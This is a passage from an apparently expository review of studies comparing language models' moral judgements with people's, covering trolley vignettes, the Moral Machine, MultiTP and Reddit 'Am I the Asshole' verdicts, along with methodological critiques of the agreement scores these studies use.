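- whether the agent benefits or only other people do.

For each feature, the researchers calculated how much changing it alters people's answers and models' answers on average. The invented example below shows what this adds to an overall score.

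| Story | People who approve | Model's predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no personal force | 90% | 90% |
| Means, no personal force | 80% | 70% |
| Side effect, personal force | 70% | 80% |
| Means, personal force | 60% | 60% |

The model predicts every majority verdict correctly, its average approval of 75% matches people's, and its predictions are off by only 5 points on average. But people's approval falls by 10 points when the harm is a means to an end and by 20 when it involves personal force, while the model predicts drops of 20 and 10 points respectively. Its predictions would get worse on new stories that varied only one of these features.

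Nie and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally agreed better with people overall, but that the models weighted the vignettes' features quite differently from how people did. The weights also varied between models from the same company and between models trained with the same technique.

Overall agreement between the models and people was low. The researchers counted a story as "yes" if more than 60% of people called the act permissible, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. GPT-4, the best model in the study, put 41.9% of the stories in the right category. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%, since 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous. Delphi, which scored over 90% on examples from its own Norm Bank, scored 22.6%. GPT-4 did better at separating the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" stories, with an AUC of 0.74.

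With only 25 respondents per story, sampling error probably put some stories in the wrong category. The results are also old, since none of the models is more recent than 2023. The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues did not measure each feature's weight separately.

An automatic search for better prompts raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement with human judgements from 32.3% to 40.4%, but lowered its AUC from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The new prompt may have led the model to give more intermediate answers, which matched more of the ambiguous stories but made it worse at telling permissible acts from impermissible ones.

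A later study also suggests that models can respond to the same feature of a dilemma as people do, but to a different degree. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people and language models both tended to reject utilitarian choices in morally complex dilemmas, but that the models were more sensitive to whether the dilemma was framed as personal.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

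Cheung, Maier and Lieder report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that models had a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not.

A single question can't separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards the word "no". A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" may have either. The researcher also has to ask a question for which "no" means acting, such as "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 80% of the time and to the second 60% of the time. Its answers then favour silence 80% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, an average of 60%. Its average rate of answering "no" is 70%. A researcher who asked only the first question would estimate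 the preference for inaction at 80% instead of 60%.

The preference for inaction also doesn't appear in every format. In one trolley dilemma, bilingual students could push a man, flip a switch or do nothing. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that 39.2% chose to do nothing, 34% chose the switch and 26.9% chose to push. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. This is only one case, and the format may have made a difference, since the question listed three options instead of asking for a "yes" or "no".

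Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models don't hold up. That conclusion seems too broad for the average ratings, because correlations have been similar across several models, sets of scenarios and prompts. But this sensitivity is a serious problem for studies that infer a moral preference from a two-option question asked in only one format.

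### The motives behind the ratings

A model could predict how people rate an act and how their ratings change, but still differ from them about why the person acted. Wu and Dreher tested this with a story set in a hospital. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Bauer tells nobody in one version, and in the others reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, an outside authority or a national newspaper.

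The human answers came from an earlier experiment with two separate samples of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version and rated Bauer on a six-point scale. Some items were about character traits, such as honesty, kindness and loyalty. Others were about whether Bauer wanted to do the right thing, help others, gain an advantage or harm others. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five language models and collected 200 responses from each model for each version and sample. Each prompt gave the model an age, a gender and student or non-student status to resemble the human respondents.

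For the smaller sample, the average character ratings of people and models correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages, one for each version of the story, and four pairs of unrelated random numbers would correlate at 0.90 or more about 5% of the time. A high correlation can also obscure an important difference. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.92, but it rated Bauer's character almost the same for going to the newspaper (4.08) as for saying nothing (4.09), whereas people gave ratings of 3.38 and 2.70.

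The table shows how the average ratings in the smaller sample changed between silence and the three kinds of disclosure taken together.

| Rating of Bauer | People | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
| Wanted to do right | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
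| Wanted to help | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Wanted to gain | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Wanted to harm | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

Both people and models rated Bauer as having better character and a stronger sense of duty when Bauer reported the fraud than when Bauer kept quiet. Every model also rated Bauer as wanting to help others more, but people did not. The estimated change in people's ratings of this motive was −0.01, with an uncertainty of about half a point either way. The averages in the larger sample show a similar change of about −0.1 for people, compared with increases of about 1.5 to 3.4 points for the models.

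After a disclosure, people were also more likely to think that Bauer wanted to harm others. Most of the increase came from the newspaper version, where the rating was 1.62 points higher than for silence. Reporting to the compliance department had almost no effect. Gemini and Llama also rated Bauer as more hostile in the newspaper version, by just over a point, so they partly matched people's ratings in a way that the averages in the table don't show. The other three models showed little or no increase.

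These differences also affect how well the models predict character ratings. In the larger sample, people rated Bauer's character only 0.19 points higher for going to the newspaper than for saying nothing. The models' ratings differed by between 0.5 and 2.3 points. One possible reason is that people saw the newspaper story as partly an attack on a colleague, while the models mostly did not treat it as one.

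Wu and Dreher also estimated how closely each motive was associated with character, comparing respondents who had read the same version. Among people, each extra point on wanting to harm others was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In four of the five models, the association was significantly weaker, and the models' figures ranged from −0.07 to +0.01. In Gemini, the difference was just short of statistical significance.

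This last result is less secure than the difference in helpful motives. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, and associations are hard to estimate when ratings hardly vary. Gemini gave the maximum on all three items about duty in every response to two versions of the story. Respondents also rated motives and character together, so it is unclear whether their view of the motives led to their view of Bauer's character or the reverse. The analysis was not preregistered. It covers a single story and models that were not the newest available when the paper appeared in September 2026, so other stories or models might give a different result.

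### Models as stand-ins for people

In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the psychologist Kurt Gray, who worked on both studies led by Dillion, asked whether researchers would still need human participants if models gave the same answers as people. The 2023 paper is more cautious than its title, predicting that models will never fully replace people. It suggests using models to try out ideas, test questions before a survey and provide a further check on human results. Models don't get tired or bored, and they can answer hundreds of questions quickly.

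The 2026 study provides some support for using models to test questions. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, so a researcher could have used them to identify the tree and kitten scenarios as confusing beforehand. Models can also help forecast experimental results. Wu and Dreher cite research in which models predicted the average effects of many social science experiments.

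In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), a reply to the 2023 paper, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues argue that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. One reason is that researchers need human answers to check whether a model's forecast was right. A model's errors on familiar scenarios may not predict its errors on a new one, and researchers run experiments mainly because they don't know what people will say.

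Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychological studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. It reproduced the original result in three of the eight studies they could analyse. In the six they could not analyse, it gave the same answer almost every time to a question on which people had varied, as if the question had a correct answer. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but some of the problem persists in newer work. Wu and Dreher cite a 2025 study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The models also often exaggerated the effects, as some do with people's preferences in road dilemmas.

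Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't solve this. If a model rates an act one point too high, the average of 500 answers will also be about one point too high. Dillion and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a language model can act as only a single participant. They added that models represent Western English speakers best and can't represent cultures missing from their training data.

Researchers often try to get more varied answers by telling a model whom to imitate. In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the age, sex, country, education, job status, religion and urban or rural home of real respondents to an international survey. The model then predicted each respondent's answers to 36 questions about family life and gender roles. Its predictions correlated with the actual answers at only 0.28. Models did better at predicting the average answers in each of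 the 32 countries, with correlations of 0.50 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1. Both are still far below the 0.97 for short moral scenarios, perhaps partly because the survey has no contrast as obvious as the one between saving a life and yelling at a waiter.

Telling a model whom to simulate also had little effect in the study of the whistleblowing doctor. The larger human sample was older, included fewer students and heard about the events second-hand, and it rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller sample did. When the prompts reproduced these differences, the models' ratings changed by less than 0.1 points. The two human samples also differed in how they were recruited, so the models' failure to reproduce the gap can't be attributed to any one detail in the prompts.

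The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because even the supporters of simulated participants want researchers to check them against people. Wu and Dreher favour studies in which models' answers supplement human ones. For example, researchers could ask people about some of the vignettes, use their answers to estimate a correction like the doubling and subtracting in the earlier example, and apply it to the model's ratings of the rest. This would fix ratings that are consistently too high or too close together, but not the ratings of helpful motives in the hospital story. The models' ratings there differed greatly between silence and disclosure, where people saw no difference, and a correction that shrank this gap to zero would also remove any differences that people do see in other stories.

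## Language models answering the Moral Machine's dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) put 50,000 randomly generated Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4, which cost more to run. He replaced the website's pictures with text listing who would die and who would survive in "Case 1" and "Case 2", then asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving".

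Takemoto used the same measure of preference as Awad and colleagues, a difference in probability called the average marginal component effect. So a model's preference for sparing the young, for example, can be compared with the 0.49 found for the Moral Machine's visitors.

### Right direction, wrong strength

Most of the four models agreed with people about saving humans over pets and more characters over fewer. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The table gives the paper's rounded results for two families of OpenAI models. A negative number means a preference for the opposite group.

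| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A preference of 0.6 corresponds to an 80/20 split, and one of 0.9 to a 95/5 split. GPT-4 favoured the same side as most people in every row except the last, but its answers largely left out the minority view. The gap for the number of characters may be larger than it looks, because the human figure in Takemoto's chart is for four extra characters, while the models' figure is an average over smaller and larger differences in number.

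Takemoto concludes that models may make more "uncompromising" decisions than people, and suggests that training rewards them for confident predictions. The comparison can't establish that models are more uncompromising, because it sets one model against a whole population. If 80% of people always saved the humans and 20% always saved the pets, the population's preference would be 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), although every person in it was uncompromising. GPT-4 could therefore be no more rigid than a typical visitor and still predict poorly how visitors split.

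Some models also had some preferences opposite to people's. Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured overweight people over athletes, people of low status over people of high status, and passengers over pedestrians. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although more people would die. It gave the same reason for saving less fit people when the two groups were equal in size. If a model trained to imitate PaLM 2's explanations learned to value saving lives, it would make the opposite choices from PaLM 2.

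### Closer than a coin toss

Ahmad and Takemoto summarised each model in one number, the Euclidean distance between its nine preferences and the human ones. GPT-4's January 2024 version was the closest, at 0.6, and two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were the furthest, at about 2.0.

As a baseline, a program that tossed a coin for every dilemma would have nine preferences of zero, which puts it about 1.1 to 1.2 from the rounded human figures. Claude 3 Opus and the median open-source model were both at 1.2. Llama models with one to eight billion parameters mostly ranged from 1.2 to 1.6. By this measure, many models were no closer to people than the coin-tossing program, even where they shared some of people's strongest preferences, because reversed or exaggerated preferences on other features cancelled out the gain.

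Larger open-source models were generally closer to people, and Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8. Newer versions were not reliably closer, and comparing one version with people was a poor guide to the next. The distance of the Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash's preference for pedestrians over passengers went from −0.7 in early versions to 0.7 in a later one, so the share of such dilemmas in which the pedestrians survived rose from about 15% to 85%.

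### The MultiTP score

Takemoto asked all his questions in English and compared the answers with worldwide averages. Jin and colleagues built a dataset called MultiTP to compare models with people in different countries. They wrote 460 short vignettes based on the Moral Machine, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each vignette twice, switching the order of the two groups, for a total of 98,440 items. They listed the groups as bullet points, without saying which one the car would have to swerve to avoid, because models reacted to the word "swerving". They tested 19 models. The oldest, GPT-3, is from 2020, and none is newer than 2024.

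MultiTP measures six preferences: for saving humans, more characters, the young, people of high status, the fit and women. Each is the share of vignettes, from 0 to 1, in which the model saves that side. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the vector of the model's six shares and the corresponding human vector, so a perfect match scores 0. If the model and the humans were at opposite extremes on all six preferences, every squared difference would be 1 and the score would be √6, or about 2.45.

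If all six gaps are equal, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 24.5 percentage points on each preference (0.6/√6 = 0.245). A single gap of 60 points and five perfect matches would give the same score. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. Ahmad and Takemoto also report 0.6 for GPT-4, but this is a much better result because their measure covers nine preferences and a gap of 10 points between two shares counts as 0.2 on their scale. GPT-4's distance is therefore equivalent to a gap of about 10 points on each preference.

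GPT-4o Mini had one of the worst scores because its answers were close to all or nothing. For example, it saved humans over pets in 100% of the vignettes. The models with the worst scores also favoured women, the young and people of high status far more than people do.

The table below shows how much such answers worsen the score. It converts Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded human preferences into approximate shares and compares them with two hypothetical programs, one that always chooses the majority's option and one that chooses at random.

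| Share saving | People | Always the majority's side | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| More characters | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| The young | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| People of high status | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| The fit | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Women | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Misalignment score | 0 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The first program predicts every majority correctly but gets the worse score. The coin toss would probably beat most of the 19 models, though its exact score would differ a little because Jin and colleagues compared models with individual countries. A good (low) score on MultiTP is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people prefer.

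Jin and colleagues say Llama 3.1 70B captures the nuances of human judgement "probabilistically". But they set every model to give its most likely answer, so each would normally answer the same item the same way each time. A model that saves the young 75% of the time has saved them in three quarters of the vignettes and the old in the rest. The human figure of 75% comes from many people, who may disagree about every vignette. The model's mix of answers could also have nothing to do with morality. Since every vignette appears in both orders, a program that always chose the upper bullet point would save each side exactly half the time and get the same 0.53 as the coin.

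A better test would compare the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it in the same dilemma. The Moral Machine has few repeated dilemmas, so researchers would have to collect new human answers for this test.

### Different languages, different wordings

The models' answers depended on the language of the prompt. Jin and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation across the 107 languages, which ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. The languages fell into four groups according to Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. The model sometimes saved animals over humans, but only in the group that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. In Hungarian, Kazakh and some other languages, it was almost indifferent between fit and unfit people.

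These groups don't seem to follow cultural lines, since one included English, Finnish and Chinese, and another included Hungarian and Uyghur. Differences in translation, or in how well the model handles each language, seem at least as likely to explain the groups as anything the model has learned about the speakers' moral views.

Jin and colleagues expected that models might match people better in widely spoken languages, but for most models they found no significant correlation between misalignment and the number of speakers, which they take as evidence against "language inequality". Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored about the same in Chinese (0.38) as in Luxembourgish (0.37), and in English (0.58) as in Catalan (0.59). However, the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a model has learned from, since some languages have many speakers but relatively little text online. The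 score also penalises random answers only lightly, so a model that understood a language badly and guessed could still score about 0.53.

Machine translation and the matching of languages with countries both make results for particular countries uncertain. Jin and colleagues checked some translations themselves and paid crowdworkers to assess 44 languages, but an awkward translation of "large man" or "executive" could still change a preference. The human data are grouped by country and the models' answers by language, so for countries with several languages the researchers averaged the scores, weighted by the number of speakers. A model's Spanish answers represent both Spain and Mexico, although people in the two countries may answer differently. Models also decline some questions, which leaves their measured preferences incomplete.

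The wording of a prompt also affects models' answers within a single language. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of the prompt and gave them to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed for 75.9% of the items, compared with the 37.5% expected from random answers. Any two paraphrases led to different answers about 19% of the time. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers about as often when asked the identical question again, but the pairs of patients in that study were chosen to be controversial.

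Changing the prompt may even reverse a model's preference. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 tended to save fewer characters, whereas Takemoto had found the opposite. The paper suggests, without testing this, that the cause may be Takemoto's phrase "better for autonomous driving", which might push a model towards an answer that sounds like good engineering. The two studies also described the dilemmas differently.

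### Larger models and reasoning models

In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* applied Takemoto's method to 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. They range from 270 million to a trillion adjustable numbers, though the sizes of some commercial models are estimates. Distance from human preferences fell slowly with size:

distance = constant × size^(−0.10).

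A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, and one a thousand times as large is about twice as close. The fitted distance is about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters, falls below that of a coin toss at roughly ten billion, and is about 0.7 at a trillion. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models. Release date made no difference once the analysis allowed for size, but nearly all the models came from the same two years, so a gradual improvement would have been hard to detect.

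Some of the 75 configurations were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their answers were closer to people's overall, mainly among the smaller models. According to the paper's fitted formula, reasoning reduces the distance from people's answers by about 30% at one billion parameters, 20% at ten billion and 9% at a hundred billion. The advantage disappears at around 500 billion.

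*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models' reasoning on trolley cases instead of car crashes. The models answered 27 cases from a web game called Absurd Trolley Problems, each under ten moral framings such as utilitarianism, altruism and family loyalty. In the game's version of the switch case, 73% of more than 15 million votes were for pulling the lever, and every model chose to pull it. In another case, where the player can save five people by dying in their place, only 38% of votes were for doing so, but every model chose to.

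Ding and colleagues found that reasoning models were more decisive but not always closer to the public. They tabulated the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 with and without reasoning. In the 20 cases with a majority verdict in the table, these models matched it 10 to 12 times, and none matched it more often with reasoning. This fits the 2026 results, in which reasoning adds little to very large models.

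The comparison with the public is rough, however, because people play the game partly for fun and some of the cases, as printed in the paper, give no alternative. One has a trolley heading towards the player's worst enemy and asks only what to do, so it is unclear what "yes" would mean. The results also changed with the framing, so a model's score under one framing is weak evidence of how it would do under another. Models were closest to the public when told to reason from altruism, fairness or virtue, and further away when told to consider family loyalty, the law or self-interest.

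### Giving the model a nationality or a political view

Telling a model whom to imitate might help if its default answers don't resemble any particular group's. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a persona before each of 10,000 dilemmas, such as "You are a conservative person" or "You are Japanese". They pooled ten nationalities as Western and ten as Eastern, and also varied age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. For each persona, they measured the distance between the model's nine preferences and those of the matching group of Moral Machine visitors.

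| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (compared with all visitors) | 0.852 | 1.015 |
| Western nationality | 0.837 | 0.783 |
| Eastern nationality | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| Older | 0.707 | 0.771 |
| Conservative | 0.901 | 1.077 |
| Progressive | 1.160 | 0.994 |

Nationality seems to help, especially for GPT-3.5. But the top row uses a different human target from the others, which could account for part of the change. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have to compare each group with the model's answers when it has no persona. GPT-4o's distance was smaller than in the top row for only six of the 14 personas.

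GPT-3.5 was closer to human judgements with 13 of the 14 personas than without one. These included opposites such as "older" and "younger", so the improvement can't come mainly from knowledge of the particular group. Asking the model to answer as a person of some kind may have been enough.

Political personas had the clearest effect, but it mostly failed to match how human preferences differed. Visitors' politics had made little difference to their preferences, but the distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive answers was 0.48, far more than between the two human groups. GPT-4o's answers favoured people of high status when it was given a conservative persona and people of low status when it was given a progressive one. These differences seem to come from political stereotypes.

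Pooling nationalities also leaves open whether a model can imitate a particular country. Japan would be a good test because Japanese visitors to the Moral Machine site had the weakest preference for saving more characters among the 130 countries in the data, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). Their preference was 0.374, or roughly a 69/31 split. If a model told that it was Japanese kept GPT-4's usual preference of over 0.9, it would favour the same side as most Japanese visitors but overestimate the size of that majority by at least 26 percentage points.

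## Predicting the spread of verdicts on personal conflicts from Reddit

Few Moral Machine dilemmas have answers from more than one person, but posts on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole often have dozens. A poster describes a conflict and asks who is at fault. Readers comment with one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. Readers can also vote comments up or down, and the verdict in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) becomes the official one.

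*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) quotes a post about an 18-year-old with social anxiety. She asked her sibling, who wrote the post, to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, which was in a locked case that only an employee could open. The sibling told her to do it herself. The top comment blamed the sibling.

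A trolley vignette states how many people will die under each option and little else. Readers of this post have to decide which details matter. They might consider the urgency of the purchase, the sister's anxiety, what siblings owe each other, or the poster's claim that she would have managed alone. They also hear only one side of the story. Posts in the collection by Lourie and colleagues average about 410 words and punctuation marks and come without coded features, so a predictor has to find the relevant details itself.

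### What people post and who judges it

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021. They identified 29 types of dilemma, asked 1,227 people to label 5,090 posts by type, and trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest. A post can belong to several types. In 44.2% of posts, someone does something that another person in the relationship disapproves of, and in 24% someone fails to do what the other person expects. Possible overreactions appear in 35.7%. Over 80% of the posts mention an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend, whereas trolley cases usually involve strangers.

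On average, 31% of the verdicts on a post condemned the author. The figure varied by type of dilemma, from 23.6% for failing to meet someone's expectations to 45.3% for cheating in a situation that depended on trust. Since every type stayed below half, a predictor that knew only the type of dilemma would always predict a verdict in the author's favour, and it would need the details of the story to do better.

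The forum's crude question may lead commenters to judge the poster's character instead of the act. The verdicts also come from people who choose to read about other people's quarrels, and about 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, add that the users' cultural background is unknown and that Americans typically dominate the forums. They took their own dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which three guests advise listeners, though the guests may avoid controversial opinions on air.

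Yudkin and colleagues compared the forum's verdicts on the 5,090 posts with those of their own participants and found a correlation of 0.59. Most posts had only three or four of these outside judges, so chance would have lowered the correlation even if both groups held the same views. The forum's views could still differ from other people's. Upvotes seem to be a smaller problem, because weighting comments by upvotes gave almost the same condemnation rates as counting each comment once, with a correlation of 0.96.

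### Scruples and the best achievable score

Scruples, released by Lourie and colleagues in 2020, contains 32,766 posts from 2018 and 2019 with 626,714 verdicts. In one part of the dataset, commenters blamed the other party in 54.4% of verdicts, the post's author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%, and asked for more information in 2.1%. The task is to predict the share of each verdict on a new post.

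To estimate the noise ceiling, the score of their imaginary oracle, the researchers treated the verdicts on each post as random draws from the community:

shares for a post ~ Dirichlet(α),

verdicts on the post ~ Multinomial(shares, number of commenters).

The Dirichlet distribution describes which splits are common across the whole collection, and the researchers estimated its parameters, α, from the data. The verdicts on a post then narrow down its likely split. In one post, the author shut the door on a salesperson, and all seven commenters sided with the author, but a larger group might not be unanimous. In a simplified version with two possible verdicts and a starting assumption worth one vote for each, seven votes out of seven give an estimated share of 8/9, or 89%. The researchers averaged the oracle's score over the likely splits.

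In simulations modelled on Scruples, this estimate of the best cross-entropy was off by only 0.1%. But the simulations assumed that commenters decide independently. If people copy earlier comments, their verdicts will be more uniform than their private opinions, and the estimate will describe the verdicts better than it describes the opinions.

The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out posts, where lower is better. The right-hand column converts it into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the verdicts people chose.

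| Predictor | Cross-entropy | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all five verdicts | 1.609 | 20% |
| The collection's overall shares for every post | about 1.13 | 32% |
| BERT | 1.086 | 34% |
| RoBERTa | 1.046 | 35% |
| RoBERTa with a Dirichlet output | 1.030 | 36% |
| Estimated best | 0.742 | 48% |

The figure of 1.13 is derived from the overall shares above, not taken from the paper. It is approximate because those shares count every verdict equally, while the scores count every post equally. It is a useful comparison because a program could reach it without reading any posts. Even the better version of RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between 1.13 and the estimated best score.

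The Dirichlet output lets a model distinguish disagreement among readers from uncertainty about which verdict they will choose. A probability of 60% from an ordinary model can mean that 60% of readers will choose that verdict, or that nearly all readers will agree, with a 60% chance that they agree on that verdict. The Dirichlet version outputs a positive number for each verdict. The proportions of these numbers give the expected shares, and a larger total means the actual shares are likely to be closer to the expected ones. With two verdicts, outputs of 60 and 40 predict a 60/40 split, give or take 5 points. Outputs of 6 and 4 predict the same split, give or take 15 points. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 mean that readers will probably agree with each other, with a 60% chance that they agree on the first verdict.

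The researchers also tested whether models could predict which of two short actions, taken from the posts' titles, people would find less ethical. In one pair, all five annotators judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model covered about 65% of the distance from an even guess to the estimated best score. Lourie and colleagues conclude that models may struggle with the full posts more because complicated stories are hard to understand than because basic moral judgement is hard. This is plausible, but the pairs may also be easier as moral questions, because randomly paired actions often differ obviously in seriousness.

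### Leniency and unstable verdicts

More recent studies have tested general-purpose language models on the posts without training them on the forum's verdicts. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, tested five models on 847 posts and found them systematically more lenient than people. Translating the posts also changed the models' verdicts, similar to the effect of prompt language on Moral Machine dilemmas.

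Models may be this lenient partly because they side with whoever is telling the story. Russo and colleagues found that models' verdicts on the original posts were close to people's when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they match, was 0.12. It rose above 0.35 when more than 90% of commenters condemned the poster. After a language model had retold the posts in neutral terms, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. The models could therefore recognise conduct that nearly everyone condemned, but did so less reliably when the person responsible described it.

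Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, systematically varied how the story was told in 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge them. Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often, 4% to 13% of the time, when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story without the forum's vocabulary, in the first or third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and found that all preserved the central conflict.

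The prompt mattered even more. Two formats that both required a fixed verdict led to the same one only 67.6% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because the sample for this test contained equal numbers of four verdicts, including "no one at fault", which is rare on the forum and especially unstable.

Models also disagree with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 posts to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2. Each model was moderately to highly consistent when rejudging the same post, but agreement between models was low. In the post about emergency contraception, two models blamed the author, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. The seven models' combined verdicts still came close to the forum's consensus in assigning blame, so their individual errors must partly cancel out.

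### Agreement falls as readers divide

Russo and colleagues compared models with the full spread of human opinion on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, using 51,776 judgements. They kept only verdicts that blamed the post's author or the other party (98.6% of the comments they collected) and treated these as calling the author's conduct unacceptable or acceptable, respectively. The published paper says that 63% of the judgements blamed the author and 27% didn't, while the preprint reverses the figures. The preprint is more likely to be right, since most verdicts in Scruples and in the data of Yudkin and colleagues favoured the author.

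The researchers sorted the dilemmas by the size of the majority into five groups of nearly equal size, from 50–60% to 90–100%. They measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 25 percentage points, and Claude models about 28. A "council", which pooled answers from all the models, had a gap of 22. Asking models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender did not help.

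The best individual models did about as well as two very simple strategies would, and the council did only slightly better. If majorities are spread evenly within each group, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of 25 points. So would a program that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time on every dilemma, without reading it.

The models did well where people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the OpenAI models. A program that always gives the same answer to a given dilemma would have a gap of about 45 points there, while one that splits its answers evenly would have a gap of only about 5. According to the preprint, even the best models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

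Some of the variety in the models' answers is random, and researchers can adjust it through a setting called temperature. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 34 points at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and 25 points at temperature 1. Random variation moves a model's share away from 0% or 100%, which reduces the gap on divided dilemmas even if the model can't identify which ones are divided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict almost every time at temperature 0.4, so asking them repeatedly would reveal little about disagreement among people.

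Also, Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models judged the neutral versions. Russo and colleagues checked with 100 people that both versions conveyed the same main facts, but didn't ask them to judge the neutral versions. Retelling a post can change a model's verdict, so it might change people's verdicts too, which could explain some of the gap between human and model judgements.

### One post with a 60/40 split

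In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, the poster has two children and refuses to help pay for a brother's graduate school, despite being able to afford it. Suppose 60% of readers find the refusal acceptable and 40% don't. The table shows four possible forecasts.

| Predicted share for "acceptable" | Majority verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | right | 40 points |
| 76% | right | 16 points |
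| 60% | right | 0 points |
| 45% | wrong | 15 points |

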